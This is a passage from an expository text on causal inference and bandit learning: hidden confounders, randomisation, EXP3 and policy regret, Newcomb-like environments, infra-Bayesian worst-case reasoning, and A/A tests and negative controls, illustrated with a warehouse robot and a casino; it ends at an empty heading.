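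The formal version of the argument is a lemma. If the observations X include every direct cause of the action A, and *x* is what the agent observed, then

P(reward | X = x, A = a) = P(reward | X = x, do(a)).

This holds whatever the rest of the causal graph looks like, even if the agent doesn't know the graph. Schulte and Poupart illustrate it with a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot goes in only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy, and each of them is healthy half the time. Healthy players close to the goal score on half their shots, and would still score on half if ordered to shoot. A coach who cannot see who is healthy also sees half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders a player at close range to shoot, the chance of a goal is only a quarter, because the player is unhealthy half the time. The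 coach also has to learn from someone else's record, a difficulty that a later section covers.

The lemma is consistent with the example of the robot that chose its grip by running averages, although the two seem to conflict. The robot was perfectly transparent to itself, because it chose using only its own past results. Those results caused its choices, so they belong in X, but the robot left them out of the comparison when it pooled all its lifts into one average per grip. This omission gave A a false lead of 20 points.

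If the robot compared only occasions with the same past results, it would find that it had used the same grip every time, because its rule leaves nothing to chance. It wouldn't be misled, but it couldn't compare the grips either. The agent also has to vary its actions when everything it knows is the same. Many learning programs do this by taking a random action a small fraction of the time. If the robot picked one box in ten at random, flipped a coin to choose the grip for each, and compared the grips on those boxes alone, it would get 60% for both.

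A fixed order of trials has the same weakness, even if it looks fair. Strictly alternating between grips A and B keeps the time of day from biasing the comparison, but it fails if two conveyor belts feed the robot in turn and one carries heavier boxes. Grip A then lifts only heavy boxes and grip B only light ones. Choosing the order at random would help the robot, but knowing exactly why it picks each grip, which is that it used the other one last time, does not.

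It is less clear whether an agent observes all the causes of its choices. Schulte and Poupart think a computer program is a favourable case, because its interface defines its possible inputs and so the causes of its outputs. This seems right for a program whose output depends only on those inputs, but a program's output can also depend on the machine it runs on. For example, a program might plan each job until a time limit runs out, and then fall back on a quick method instead of a thorough one. When the server is busy, the program falls back more often, and the job also takes longer to run. If its records don't show that the limit ran out, the program will conclude that the quick method is slow.

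Lange and Kording argue that agents do well to treat their own actions as free interventions, whether or not those actions are independent of the surroundings. This habit may be useful, but it does not make the actions independent, and the proof requires that they are.

### The casino

Bareinboim and colleagues built their best-known example on the fact that people are often unaware of what influences them. A casino has noticed that it can predict which of two slot machines a gambler will choose from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Gamblers do not realise that either affects them. The casino installs machines that detect drunkenness and set their payouts accordingly. The table shows the chance of winning in each of the four situations, which are equally common, and a star marks the machine that the gambler is inclined to play.

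| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination get the starred cells, which average 15%. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so inspectors assign gamblers from the floor to machines at random. Each machine's four cells average 30%, so the casino passes. A gambler who always played the machine they were not inclined to play would get the unstarred cells, which average 45%.

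The inspectors' trial correctly showed that each machine pays out 30% of the time when a coin flip picks it. But choosing by coin flip discarded the gamblers' inclinations, which carried information about the hidden situation. A gambler who feels drawn to machine 1 is either sober with no lights blinking or drunk with the lights blinking, and machine 2 pays more in both cases. The inclination rules out two of the four situations, and the gambler can use it without knowing what causes it. Somebody who could see the drunkenness and the lights would choose the same machines and also win 45% of the time, so the inclination gives all the information that matters here.

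One can work out the 45% without asking anybody to go against their inclination. Half of the gamblers whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have played it anyway, and the records from the casino floor show that such gamblers win 15% of the time. If *x* is the winning rate of the other half, then

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × *x* = 0.30,

so *x* is 0.45. Neither the trial nor the floor records could have shown this alone. The algebra works when there are only two actions. With more, an agent can stop just before it acts, note what it was about to do, and then choose at random, keeping a separate tally for each inclination.

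Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. They used Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. A player who used it and ignored the inclination won about 150 fewer times than one who always chose the better machine, the same shortfall as choosing at random. A player who kept separate tallies for each inclination fell short by only about 11 wins, and the researchers' own version fell short by about 1.

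The difference between 11 and 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' version used the records of ordinary gamblers from the start, while the player with separate tallies did not. A referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed this out and also objected that once the player can observe the inclination, the puzzle is an ordinary problem in which an agent sees some information before it chooses. Bareinboim and colleagues agreed in reply that treating the inclination as information was the essence of their proposal. The lasting point seems to be that designers had not thought of an agent's own first impulse as something worth recording.

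An inclination toward one action can sometimes help an agent by carrying information about a cause it cannot see. Suppose the two operators still work beside the robot and reach for the grips as they did in the old log. The robot can use either A or the rubber-padded grip C, which lifts 90% of damp boxes and 50% of dry ones. Used all day, C lifts 70% of boxes and A lifts 60%. But if the robot uses A whenever the operator reaches for A, and C otherwise, it lifts 81%, because the operator's choice correctly indicates whether the boxes are damp or dry 90% of the time. A doctor's hunch about which drug to prescribe could be informative in the same way if it responds to something about the patient that isn't in the chart.

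Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee treat the idea in general terms in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They define counterfactual policies, which take the agent's first intended action as an input, and describe a form of randomisation for learning the best one. They recommend these policies for agents that have their own biases and operate in adversarial surroundings. They also analyse a trade-off between a policy's performance and how much autonomy the agent keeps.

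Schulte and Poupart reply that the casino is a problem for people but not usually for programs, because people may not know what influences their choices, whereas a program's inputs can be inspected. That fits the two-grip robot, which has no impulses beyond its software. It fits less well when the agent includes people, as a hospital or a laboratory does. The casino example also assumes fixed payouts. A casino that noticed its customers going against their inclinations would change the payouts, and an agent facing an opponent that reacts in this way needs the methods in the next section.

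### Does randomisation control for unknown factors?

Statisticians and philosophers have argued about Fisher's idea for decades. Senn quotes two eminent statisticians whose views were the opposite of what their relationships with Fisher would suggest. Jerzy Neyman, whom Fisher detested, thought that "without randomization an experiment has little value", while Debabrata Basu, who admired Fisher, found "no satisfactory answer to the question why randomize".

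The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Worrall, quoted by Senn (2012) in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*. A coin flip will probably balance any particular factor between two groups, but indefinitely many factors might matter, so for all anyone knows, the chance that at least one is unbalanced could be high. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2013) goes further and argues that no finite number of coin flips can control an infinite number of factors.

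Worrall is right that randomisation can't be expected to balance every factor. If each of 100 independent factors has a 5% chance of being badly unbalanced, the chance that at least one of them is badly unbalanced is more than 99%. So Deaton and Cartwright are right to reject the common claim that randomisation makes two groups alike in every respect except the treatment.

But the comparison doesn't require every factor to be balanced. In Deaton and Cartwright's equation, the error is the difference between the groups in the combined effect of all the other causes, so an excess of one can offset a shortage of another. The error also doesn't have to grow with the number of factors. Suppose the robot's score for each lift varies with a standard deviation of 10, and it makes 50 lifts with each grip. If a single hidden factor causes all of this variation, the standard error of the difference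 is 2. If 100 independent factors cause it, each with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is still 2. Some of the 100 will certainly be unbalanced, but each has little effect. However many causes there are, together they can't produce more variation than the scores have, and the experimenter can measure that variation by comparing lifts made with the same grip.

Senn writes that the theory of randomisation relies on the factors *not* being balanced. The standard error allows for imbalance, so if a hidden mechanism balanced every factor, the usual calculation would make the margin of error too wide. I think this answers Worrall's argument, at least as an argument that hidden factors invalidate the results of randomised trials.

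The critics have a stronger objection, which is that a long-run average tells us little about the trial at hand. Suppose the manager finds out after a trial that grip A got seven of the ten morning boxes. Averaged over all the trials that might have happened, the coin favours neither grip, but in this one A had an advantage of 16 points. The manager should therefore compare the grips within the morning and within the afternoon, since having randomised the trial does not justify ignoring a known advantage.

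In his 2026 paper, Senn concedes this and proposes a compromise. An experimenter may rely on the long-run behaviour of the coin for factors that nobody has seen, but not for those that somebody has seen. Senn uses a game of dice to show how new information should change an inference. The chance that two dice add up to ten is 1 in 12. If somebody rolls one die and hides it under a cup, the chance is still 1 in 12 for a player who has not looked. Once the player looks, the chance rises to 1 in 6 if the die shows a six and falls to zero if it shows a two. An unlucky split between morning and afternoon is like the die under the cup. The robot cannot see it, so it may go on using its standard error of 22 points.

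An agent should therefore also avoid leaving to chance what it can control. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* recommends unrestricted randomisation only where there is no reliable information about the other causes, and notes that other ways of assigning treatments balance the known factors better. Pairing lifts in time is a mild form of this advice, and few defenders of randomisation would object to it. Fisher's own school at Rothamsted was known for designs that grouped similar plots of land and randomised within the groups.

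Deaton and Cartwright argue more broadly that randomised trials don't deserve the special status people give them. A trial describes only the cases in it, and its result may not hold elsewhere, as the manager with the rubber pad discovered. Even for the cases in the trial, an unbiased estimate may be far from the truth. An estimate that is two points too high on average, with a standard error of three points, will usually be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a standard error of 22. An agent that already understands most of the causes at work may well get the more precise kind of estimate by matching or by controlling conditions in a laboratory.

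But it would have to know that the bias is about two points and not 32, which requires knowing about the hidden factor. The manager who trusted the operators' log also had a very precise estimate. Deaton and Cartwright accept that matching and laboratory control do not protect against important unknown causes, while a randomised estimate is unbiased whether or not anyone has observed those causes.

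## Can an agent do well with no model of the hidden factor?

A robot that chooses its grip for each box by flipping a fair coin learns which grip is better, but it keeps using the worse one about half the time. To lift as many boxes as possible, it has to favour the grip that has done better so far, even though a hidden factor may be about to change the results. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that an agent can do this with a guarantee that assumes almost nothing about how rewards arise.

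### Regret

The robot's problem can be described as a table with a row for each box and a column for each grip. Each entry is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the robot would earn by using that grip on that box. Somebody fills in the whole table, in any pattern, before the first box arrives, and the robot sees only the entries it picks. The table has no column for the hour or the humidity, because the rewards already include their effects, along with the effects of any cause that nobody has thought of. Auer and colleagues give the example of choosing a route for data through a network, where the costs may not fit any statistical model.

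Regret is how much less the agent earned than the best fixed action would have over the same period. If grip A would have lifted 6,000 boxes, grip B would have lifted 5,500, and the robot lifted 5,800, its regret is 200. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of trials, so that the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero.

No deterministic rule can guarantee that the robot will do nearly as well as the better of its two grips. Anyone who knows the rule can work out which grip the robot will use on each box, and fill in the table with a 0 (failure) for that grip and a 1 (success) for the other. The robot then lifts nothing. Over 10,000 boxes the two columns add up to 10,000, so one of the grips would have lifted at least 5,000 if the robot had used it every time. If the robot chooses at random, the person filling in the table may know its algorithm and still not know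 which grip it will use on each box.

### How EXP3 works

The algorithm is called EXP3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It has one setting, γ, between 0 and 1, which controls how much it explores. With K actions, it works like this:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Set each action's probability to (1 − γ) times its share of the total weight, plus γ/K.
3. Draw an action with these probabilities and collect the reward.
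4. Divide the reward by the probability of the action drawn. This is the action's estimated reward, and every other action gets an estimate of 0.
5. Multiply the weight of the action drawn by exp(γ × estimated reward / K), and go back to step 2.

Suppose γ is 0.1, and the robot draws grip A for the first box and lifts the box. The probability of A was one half, so the estimated reward is 2 and A's weight rises to about 1.105. The robot then has about a 52% chance of using A for the next box. If it had dropped the first box, the weights would have stayed the same.

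The division in step 4 is the same correction that gave the right success rates when the robot's odds changed at noon. If the robot uses grip B only 5% of the time, the estimate for a box that B would lift is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1, the true reward. This holds for each box separately, so it doesn't matter whether conditions were the same for earlier boxes. The average is correct only if every action has some chance of being drawn, which is why step 2 adds γ/K.

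The proof follows the total weight, which grows only when the robot earns something. The total is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, and that weight grows exponentially with the action's estimated rewards. So if one grip would have done very well, the total weight must be large, and it can only have become large if the robot earned nearly as much. In exact terms, the expected regret is at most

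(e − 1) × γ × G + (K ln K) / γ,

where G is what the best fixed action would have earned. More exploration raises the left-hand term, and slower learning raises the right-hand one. Since G cannot exceed the number of trials T, a suitable γ gives

expected regret ≤ 2.63 × √(T K ln K).

For two grips and 10,000 boxes, the best γ is about 0.009 and the bound is about 310 lost successes, or 3 per 100 boxes. The bound is 31 per 100 for a run of 100 boxes, which is a weak guarantee, and 0.3 per 100 for a run of a million. Auer and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is some table on which its expected regret is at least √(KT)/20, or about 7 lost successes in 10,000 boxes.

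The 310 is an average over the robot's random draws. A single run can go much worse, with a regret on the order of T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for 10,000 boxes. Auer and colleagues give a modified version that limits the regret of a single run, but only loosely, to about 2,700 boxes in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

### What a fixed action leaves out

Suppose the engineers rebuild grip B so that it lifts 40% of boxes in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, the reverse of grip A. Using either grip all day lifts 60%. Switching at noon would lift 80%, but regret is measured only against using one grip all day, so a robot with zero regret may still lift only 60%. Keeping a grip after a success and switching after a failure would lift about 70%, because the robot would spend about three-quarters of its time on whichever grip is currently better. It could follow this rule without having a clock or knowing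 that the hour matters.

The robot can do better if its designer lists better strategies in advance. A version of the algorithm called EXP4 takes a pool of N strategies, and its regret is measured against the best of them, with K ln N replacing K ln K in the bound. For a pool of 1,000, the regret over 10,000 boxes is at most about 980. Suppose the pool includes "use A for 50 boxes, then B for 50", which happens to fit a day on which 50 boxes arrive before noon and 50 after. That strategy would lift about 8,000 boxes, so the robot can expect to lift at least 7,000. The designer doesn't need to know why changing grips every 50 boxes helps, but someone has to include that strategy in the pool. The pool can be large, because a million strategies would raise the bound only to about 1,380.

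Auer and colleagues also have a version that bounds how far the agent can fall behind any sequence of actions. The bound rises with the number of times the sequence changes action. In the warehouse, the best sequence changes grip at noon and again overnight, or 199 times in 100 days. The bound then exceeds 10,000 boxes, so it guarantees nothing.

### Environments that respond to the agent

The table of rewards was complete before the first box arrived, whereas a casino can watch its customers and adjust its machines. The EXP3 bound still holds if the casino knows the algorithm and sees every past choice, as long as it cannot predict the next random draw, but low regret may no longer mean that the agent has done well.

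Suppose the casino gives both machines a 20% chance of winning if the customer last played machine 1, and a 40% chance if the customer last played machine 2. A customer who always plays machine 1 wins 20% of the time. On each play, machine 2 would have had the same 20% chance of winning, so the customer's regret is practically zero. Yet a customer who always played machine 2 would win 40% of the time.

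Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the definition of regret, which compares the agent with an impossible alternative that plays a different action while the environment keeps responding to the agent's actual actions. They point out that an algorithm could even keep its regret low by causing the environment to make every action equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

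Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start, with the environment responding to that action. The customer who always plays machine 1 has a policy regret of 20 wins per 100 plays.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. The proof uses an environment where everything depends on the agent's first action. Suppose one of the robot's two grips will wreck the conveyor if used on the first box, and the robot is more likely to start with that grip. The robot then has at least an even chance of lifting nothing afterwards, no matter how it learns, whereas always using the other grip would have avoided the damage. If the conveyor breaks, the robot's ordinary regret is still zero, because both grips are equally useless after the first box.

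An agent can achieve more if the environment has a short memory. Arora and colleagues run an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3 in batches. The algorithm picks an action, repeats it for the whole batch, and learns only from the average result. If the environment's response depends only on the current action and the previous *m*, then from the (*m* + 1)th trial of each batch onwards it responds as if the agent had always played that action. For a fixed number of actions, the policy regret over T trials then grows no faster than T^(2/3). With two actions, 10,000 trials and a memory of one previous action, the bound is about 1,900, roughly six times the bound for an environment that doesn't respond to past actions.

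### Environments that respond to the strategy

An environment may also respond to what it expects the agent to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Comparing the two kinds of day would probably favour careful driving, because the harm it prevents outweighs the longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and known to be careful, other drivers cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The comparison measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

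The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

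Bell and colleagues study a repeated version with smaller rewards, in which the predictor knows the agent's strategy but not its random draws. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, then

- taking one box earns 10*p* on average;
- taking both earns 10*p* + 5.

Whatever *p* is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But an agent that always takes both boxes earns 5 per round, while an agent that always takes one box earns 10.

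Many learning programs keep a running estimate of what each action is worth and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring and settles on a strategy, the strategy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action it uses is the best available given that the agent has that strategy. In this game the only ratifiable strategy is to take both boxes every time, so the program can't settle on the better strategy of taking one box. EXP3 can't either, because each time it takes one box it adds 5 to its ordinary regret, and its regret bound limits this to at most about 930 of 10,000 rounds on average. In this game, an agent can keep its ordinary regret low only by adopting the worse strategy.

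The result depends on what the predictor can see. If it predicted each choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent could not randomise unpredictably, the game would become an ordinary learning problem, and taking one box would pay better if the predictor were accurate enough.

Some of these programs never settle on a strategy. In another puzzle, Death uses the agent's strategy to predict whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and goes there before the agent chooses. The best way to avoid Death is to choose a city by coin flip, because Death knows the strategy but can't predict how the coin will land. A program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't settle on choosing each city half the time, so its strategy keeps changing.

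### Partial models

An agent can work with a partial model, describing the features of the world that it understands and preparing for the worst in the rest.

The basic rule is maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms about preferences in 1989. The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

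*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox, an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are usually indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the same urn, but they will pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No single probability of red explains this, because if a winning bet pays $100, the expected values of betting on red and betting on black must add up to $100 for each urn. A set of probabilities can explain it. If the chance of red from the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet on that urn is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn.

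The rule sometimes favours randomising. Grip A lifts 80% of dry boxes and 40% of damp ones, while the rubber-padded grip C lifts 50% of dry boxes and 90% of damp ones. If the robot knows these rates but not when each applies, A guarantees only 40% and C only 50%. Choosing between them by coin flip guarantees an average of 65%, whether the boxes are dry or damp. The robot can do this without a variable for the hour or any knowledge of what makes the rates change.

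Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on such sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory separates uncertainty that an agent can sensibly express as a probability from "Knightian" uncertainty, for which the agent has no grounds to choose a probability. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. When an observation rules out a possible course of events, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops that course from its calculation, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value it expected from that course as a constant. This prevents a plan that looked best at the outset from looking worse merely because time has passed.

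Kosoy's thesis shows how a partial model can be learned. In one example, a program sets the traffic lights where two roads from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, cross a third road. The residents make a steady average number of trips, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The program's hypotheses specify the average number of trips but not the split. The program can learn the average from experience while setting the lights for the worst possible split. Kosoy proves that the program's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of days.

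This is a weaker kind of regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define it as

T × (best worst-case reward under the true model) − (reward earned).

So the agent is compared with someone who knows which partial model is true but not what the environment will do within it. The comparison still makes sense if the environment responds to everything the agent has done, because the worst case already covers those responses. Appel and Kosoy chose this measure partly because the usual one, regret relative to the best action in hindsight, must in some tasks grow exponentially with the number of decisions in each trial.

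The true world still has to fit at least one of the agent's partial models, but this is much easier to achieve than a complete and accurate description. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can use fixed probabilities to describe how objects move, but can only use a set of possibilities to describe how people behave. If something happens that the set does not allow, the guarantee no longer holds.

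Computation can also be an obstacle, because Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm is not efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the reward and the constraints are linear. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for them.

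### Is it too cautious?

An agent that always plans for the worst will pass up good opportunities when the world is not adversarial. Aryal and colleagues measured how much this can reduce an agent's reward. In their test, each agent chose repeatedly between two options, one that gave a point 70% of the time and one that gave a point 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent never assigned one.

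| Actual chance of a risky world | Bayesian's initial estimate | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |

In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent gave up 0.4 points on almost every choice to avoid a trap that was rarely there. In the mostly risky worlds, it did no better than a Bayesian with the right estimate, but far better than one whose estimate was badly wrong.

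The last row compares it with a very unfortunate opponent. The reported losses imply that in a risky world the trapped option was worse by 9.6 points per choice on average. Even a Bayesian agent would therefore avoid an option it knew to be otherwise better if it put the chance of a trap above 4%. An agent maximizing expected value should be cautious when the possible loss is this large, unless it is nearly certain that the loss won't happen. The case for worst-case reasoning is stronger where nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

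Choosing the set is also difficult. A set wide enough to cover every cause nobody has thought of would include worlds in which both grips drop every box. The two grips then have the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. With a narrower set, the agent's behaviour depends on which worlds the designer included, much as a Bayesian agent's depends on its initial probabilities.

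Defenders answer that the rule does not require the agent to believe the world is hostile. Kosoy describes the opponent in the mathematics as merely a way to represent aversion to risks the agent can't quantify. Appel and Kosoy add that low regret on every model in the class also lets an agent take advantage of a friendly world. If several partial models are true at once, the agent must earn at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. For example, the robot might consider both "grip C lifts between 50% and 90% of boxes" and "grip C lifts 90%". In a warehouse where every box is damp, both are true, so if the robot has low regret, its success rate has to approach 90%.

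This works only if the class contains the narrower model. Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent that knew only that one option gave a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. It always chose the second, and would have kept doing so however often the first did better. They defend this because an adversary could be making the first option look attractive to lure the agent. If the cause is only damp cardboard, the agent gives up those rewards without any benefit.

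## Can an agent tell from its own data that a cause is missing?

An agent can follow EXP3, or plan for the worst case, without finding out whether a hidden factor affects its results. To find out, it has to search its own records for signs of one. In two situations, the records contain no such signs, no matter how many trials they cover.

### Two limits

A hidden common cause can reproduce any association between one action and one outcome. The operators' log contains four combinations of grip and result, in these proportions:

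| | Box came up | Box fell |
|---|---|---|
| Grip A | 38% | 12% |
| Grip B | 22% | 28% |

A second warehouse could have a log with exactly the same percentages even though the grip makes no difference to any box. It would hold four kinds of box, one for each combination of grip and result, in the same proportions as those combinations in the first log. Something about the first two kinds always makes the operator choose grip A. One of these kinds comes up with either grip, and the other falls with either grip. The remaining two kinds differ in the same way, but they always make the operator choose grip B. This construction works for any table of actions and outcomes, because the hidden factor can have one value for each cell. So no test that uses only the grips and the results can show whether grip A causes its 32-point lead.

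A coin flip avoids this problem because the agent knows, from outside the table, that the coin is independent of everything else that affects the outcome.

The other undetectable case is a factor that takes a new value on every trial, independently of its last value and of the action. The hour is such a factor when the dispatcher calls the robot at random times, so the robot's records then look just like those of a grip that works 60% of the time. The unexplained variation that an agent attributes to chance may come from ordinary causes that change too quickly to leave a pattern.

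An agent can make progress if the hidden factor lasts for more than one trial, or if its records include something besides the action and the outcome.

### Patterns in the errors

When boxes arrive in their normal order, neighbouring lifts nearly always take place in the same half of the day, so their results are correlated. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The chance of success is 0.2 above its average in the morning and 0.2 below it in the afternoon, so the hour contributes 0.2² = 0.04 of that variance. Neighbouring lifts have this part in common and nothing else, which makes their correlation

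0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17.

If the lifts were independent, the correlation calculated from *n* of them would typically differ from zero by about 1/√*n*, the standard error. A correlation of 0.17 is two standard errors when *n* is about 150, or a day and a half of boxes. Even then the robot would miss the pattern about half the time, because chance lowers the measured correlation as often as it raises it. To have an 80% chance of noticing the pattern, the robot needs nearly 300 lifts.

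To find this pattern, the robot only has to keep its results in order. It doesn't need a clock or a variable for the hour. It can find the pattern sooner if it happens to guess how long conditions last. The first 50 lifts of the day should include about 40 successes and the next 50 about 20. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5, so one day is enough. But if the robot compares whole days, it will find about 60 successes in each and no sign of the pattern.

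The test assumes that the errors of a complete model would be independent of each other. If the agent's errors are correlated, it learns that its model is wrong but not what is missing. A dropped box might bend the gripper for the next few lifts, in which case one failure causes another and the surroundings play no part. The correlation also doesn't show that the factor is a confounder. It would be 0.17 even if the robot chose its grips by coin flip, which would make the comparison between them fair.

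An agent with a clock can sort its results by time of day, as researchers did with the language model GPT-4o in a study described in a later section.

*Inferring Time-delayed Causal Relations in POMDPs* (Liang and Boularias, 2021) presents a learning program that adds variables to its model in response to unexplained variation. The program starts with no hidden variables and tries to predict each observation from the one before. Where its predictions remain too uncertain, it searches for an earlier event that would have reduced the uncertainty and adds a timer that counts the steps since that event. In the paper's example, a robot sees a door open on some attempts and not on others, although the camera image is the same each time. The attempts succeed after somebody has turned the key, so the program adds a timer for that event.

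The idea came from a failed attempt to predict rewards in the video game *Doom*. The program could not observe its ammunition count, and a shot did nothing if it came fewer than 18 steps after the previous one. Liang and Boularias report that their method reconstructed these dependencies from the data.

The designer has to decide how much uncertainty should make the program search for a missing cause. If the threshold is too low, the program will search for causes of pure chance, and if it is too high, the program will ignore real causes. The program also builds its memories from what it has observed. The warehouse robot has never observed the time of day, though a memory of its last few results would be a rough substitute. Some agents go further and form something like an internal clock, as a later section explains.

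### Comparing a strategy with itself

Companies often compare two versions of a web page with an A/B test, which shows the new version to randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Google among the many companies that make decisions this way. In an A/A test, both groups get the same version, so any difference beyond chance must come from something other than the page.

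The warehouse manager could run an A/A test by putting two labels, A1 and A2, on the same grip. If the morning operator uses A1 for 90% of boxes and the afternoon operator uses it for 10%, A1 will lift 76% of its boxes and A2 will lift 44%. Both labels refer to the same grip, so the manager knows that something is wrong with how the operators choose between them, but not what. This avoids the first limit because the manager knows in advance that the true difference is zero.

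*Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes a fault in software that a company used to assign millions of users to hundreds of experiments at once. An A/A test revealed that the groups were not the sizes the experimenters had set. Assignments in different experiments were also correlated, which can make one experiment a confounder in another. If the users who get a new checkout page are also more likely to get a new search page, the search page may get credit for sales that the checkout page produced.

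A series of A/A tests can also show that the margin of error is wrong. Suppose the manager flips a fair coin once a day to decide which label the robot uses in the morning, and the robot uses the other label in the afternoon. Neither label has an advantage in the long run, but each day one leads by about 40 points. The usual formula for 50 lifts per label gives a standard error of only 10 points, so nearly every test appears to show a large difference between two identical grips. The standard error is too small because the formula applies when the label is chosen at random for each lift, and the manager made one random choice for all 100 lifts.

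If the robot assigns the labels by flipping a coin for every lift, both labels succeed on about 60% of boxes, and the A/A test doesn't reveal that the hour matters. The test also can't detect problems that arise only when the two versions differ. For example, a worker might steady the box when the robot uses a grip he distrusts.

Researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison in existing medical records. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* compared 605,453 people vaccinated against flu on an odd-numbered date with 571,291 vaccinated on an even-numbered date. Hardly anyone chooses an appointment because the date is odd, so the two groups should have similar health risks afterwards, and a difference would suggest a fault in the data or the analysis. But everyone in this comparison had the vaccine, so it cannot show whether people who get vaccinated are healthier than those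 who don't.

### Outcomes that the action cannot affect

Negative controls can detect that kind of difference. The idea comes from the laboratory, where a biologist might repeat an experiment without the active ingredient to check that the effect disappears. Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain that the action under study must not affect a negative control outcome, but the hidden factors that might distort the original comparison must also distort the comparison for this outcome.

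*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people were less likely to go into hospital during the flu season, but the difference was almost the same before the season began, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. This suggests that the people who got vaccinated were healthier to start with.

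The warehouse manager can do the same if a scanner reads the label on each box before the robot touches it. Suppose the scanner can read 95% of dry labels and 75% of damp ones. In the operators' log, it will have read 93% of the labels on grip A's boxes and 77% of those on grip B's. The grip can't have affected a scan that came before it, so the manager can conclude that some other factor must connect the two, even without having thought of damp.

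The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Damp affects lifting twice as much as scanning, so it creates a false difference of 32 points in lifting but only 16 in scanning. A manager who subtracted the scanning difference from the lifting difference would still credit grip A with a lead of 16 points. Correcting a result with negative controls requires further assumptions about how the hidden factor's effects on the two outcomes are related.

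The two conditions can also be hard to justify. The first requires knowing that one thing does not affect another, and for drugs Bots and colleagues recommend checking product labels, textbooks, case reports, trials and animal studies. The second requires some idea of what the hidden factor is. If the scanner read damp labels as well as dry ones, it would read the same share of both grips' boxes, and the manager would wrongly conclude that the comparison was fair. *Negative controls* adds that two biases in opposite directions can cancel and hide the problem, and that a false association can come from measurement error or from how people entered the study, even without a confounder.

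Bots and colleagues also describe an approach by Schuemie and colleagues that uses dozens of drugs known not to cause the outcome, 37 in one of the original examples and 67 in the other. It measures how strongly each drug appears to cause the outcome in the records. The spread of these false effects shows how large an apparent effect has to be before it is surprising. The approach doesn't require matching each control drug to a particular hidden factor, but it assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution and that the bias in the comparison of interest comes from the same distribution.

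### Looking for hidden common causes

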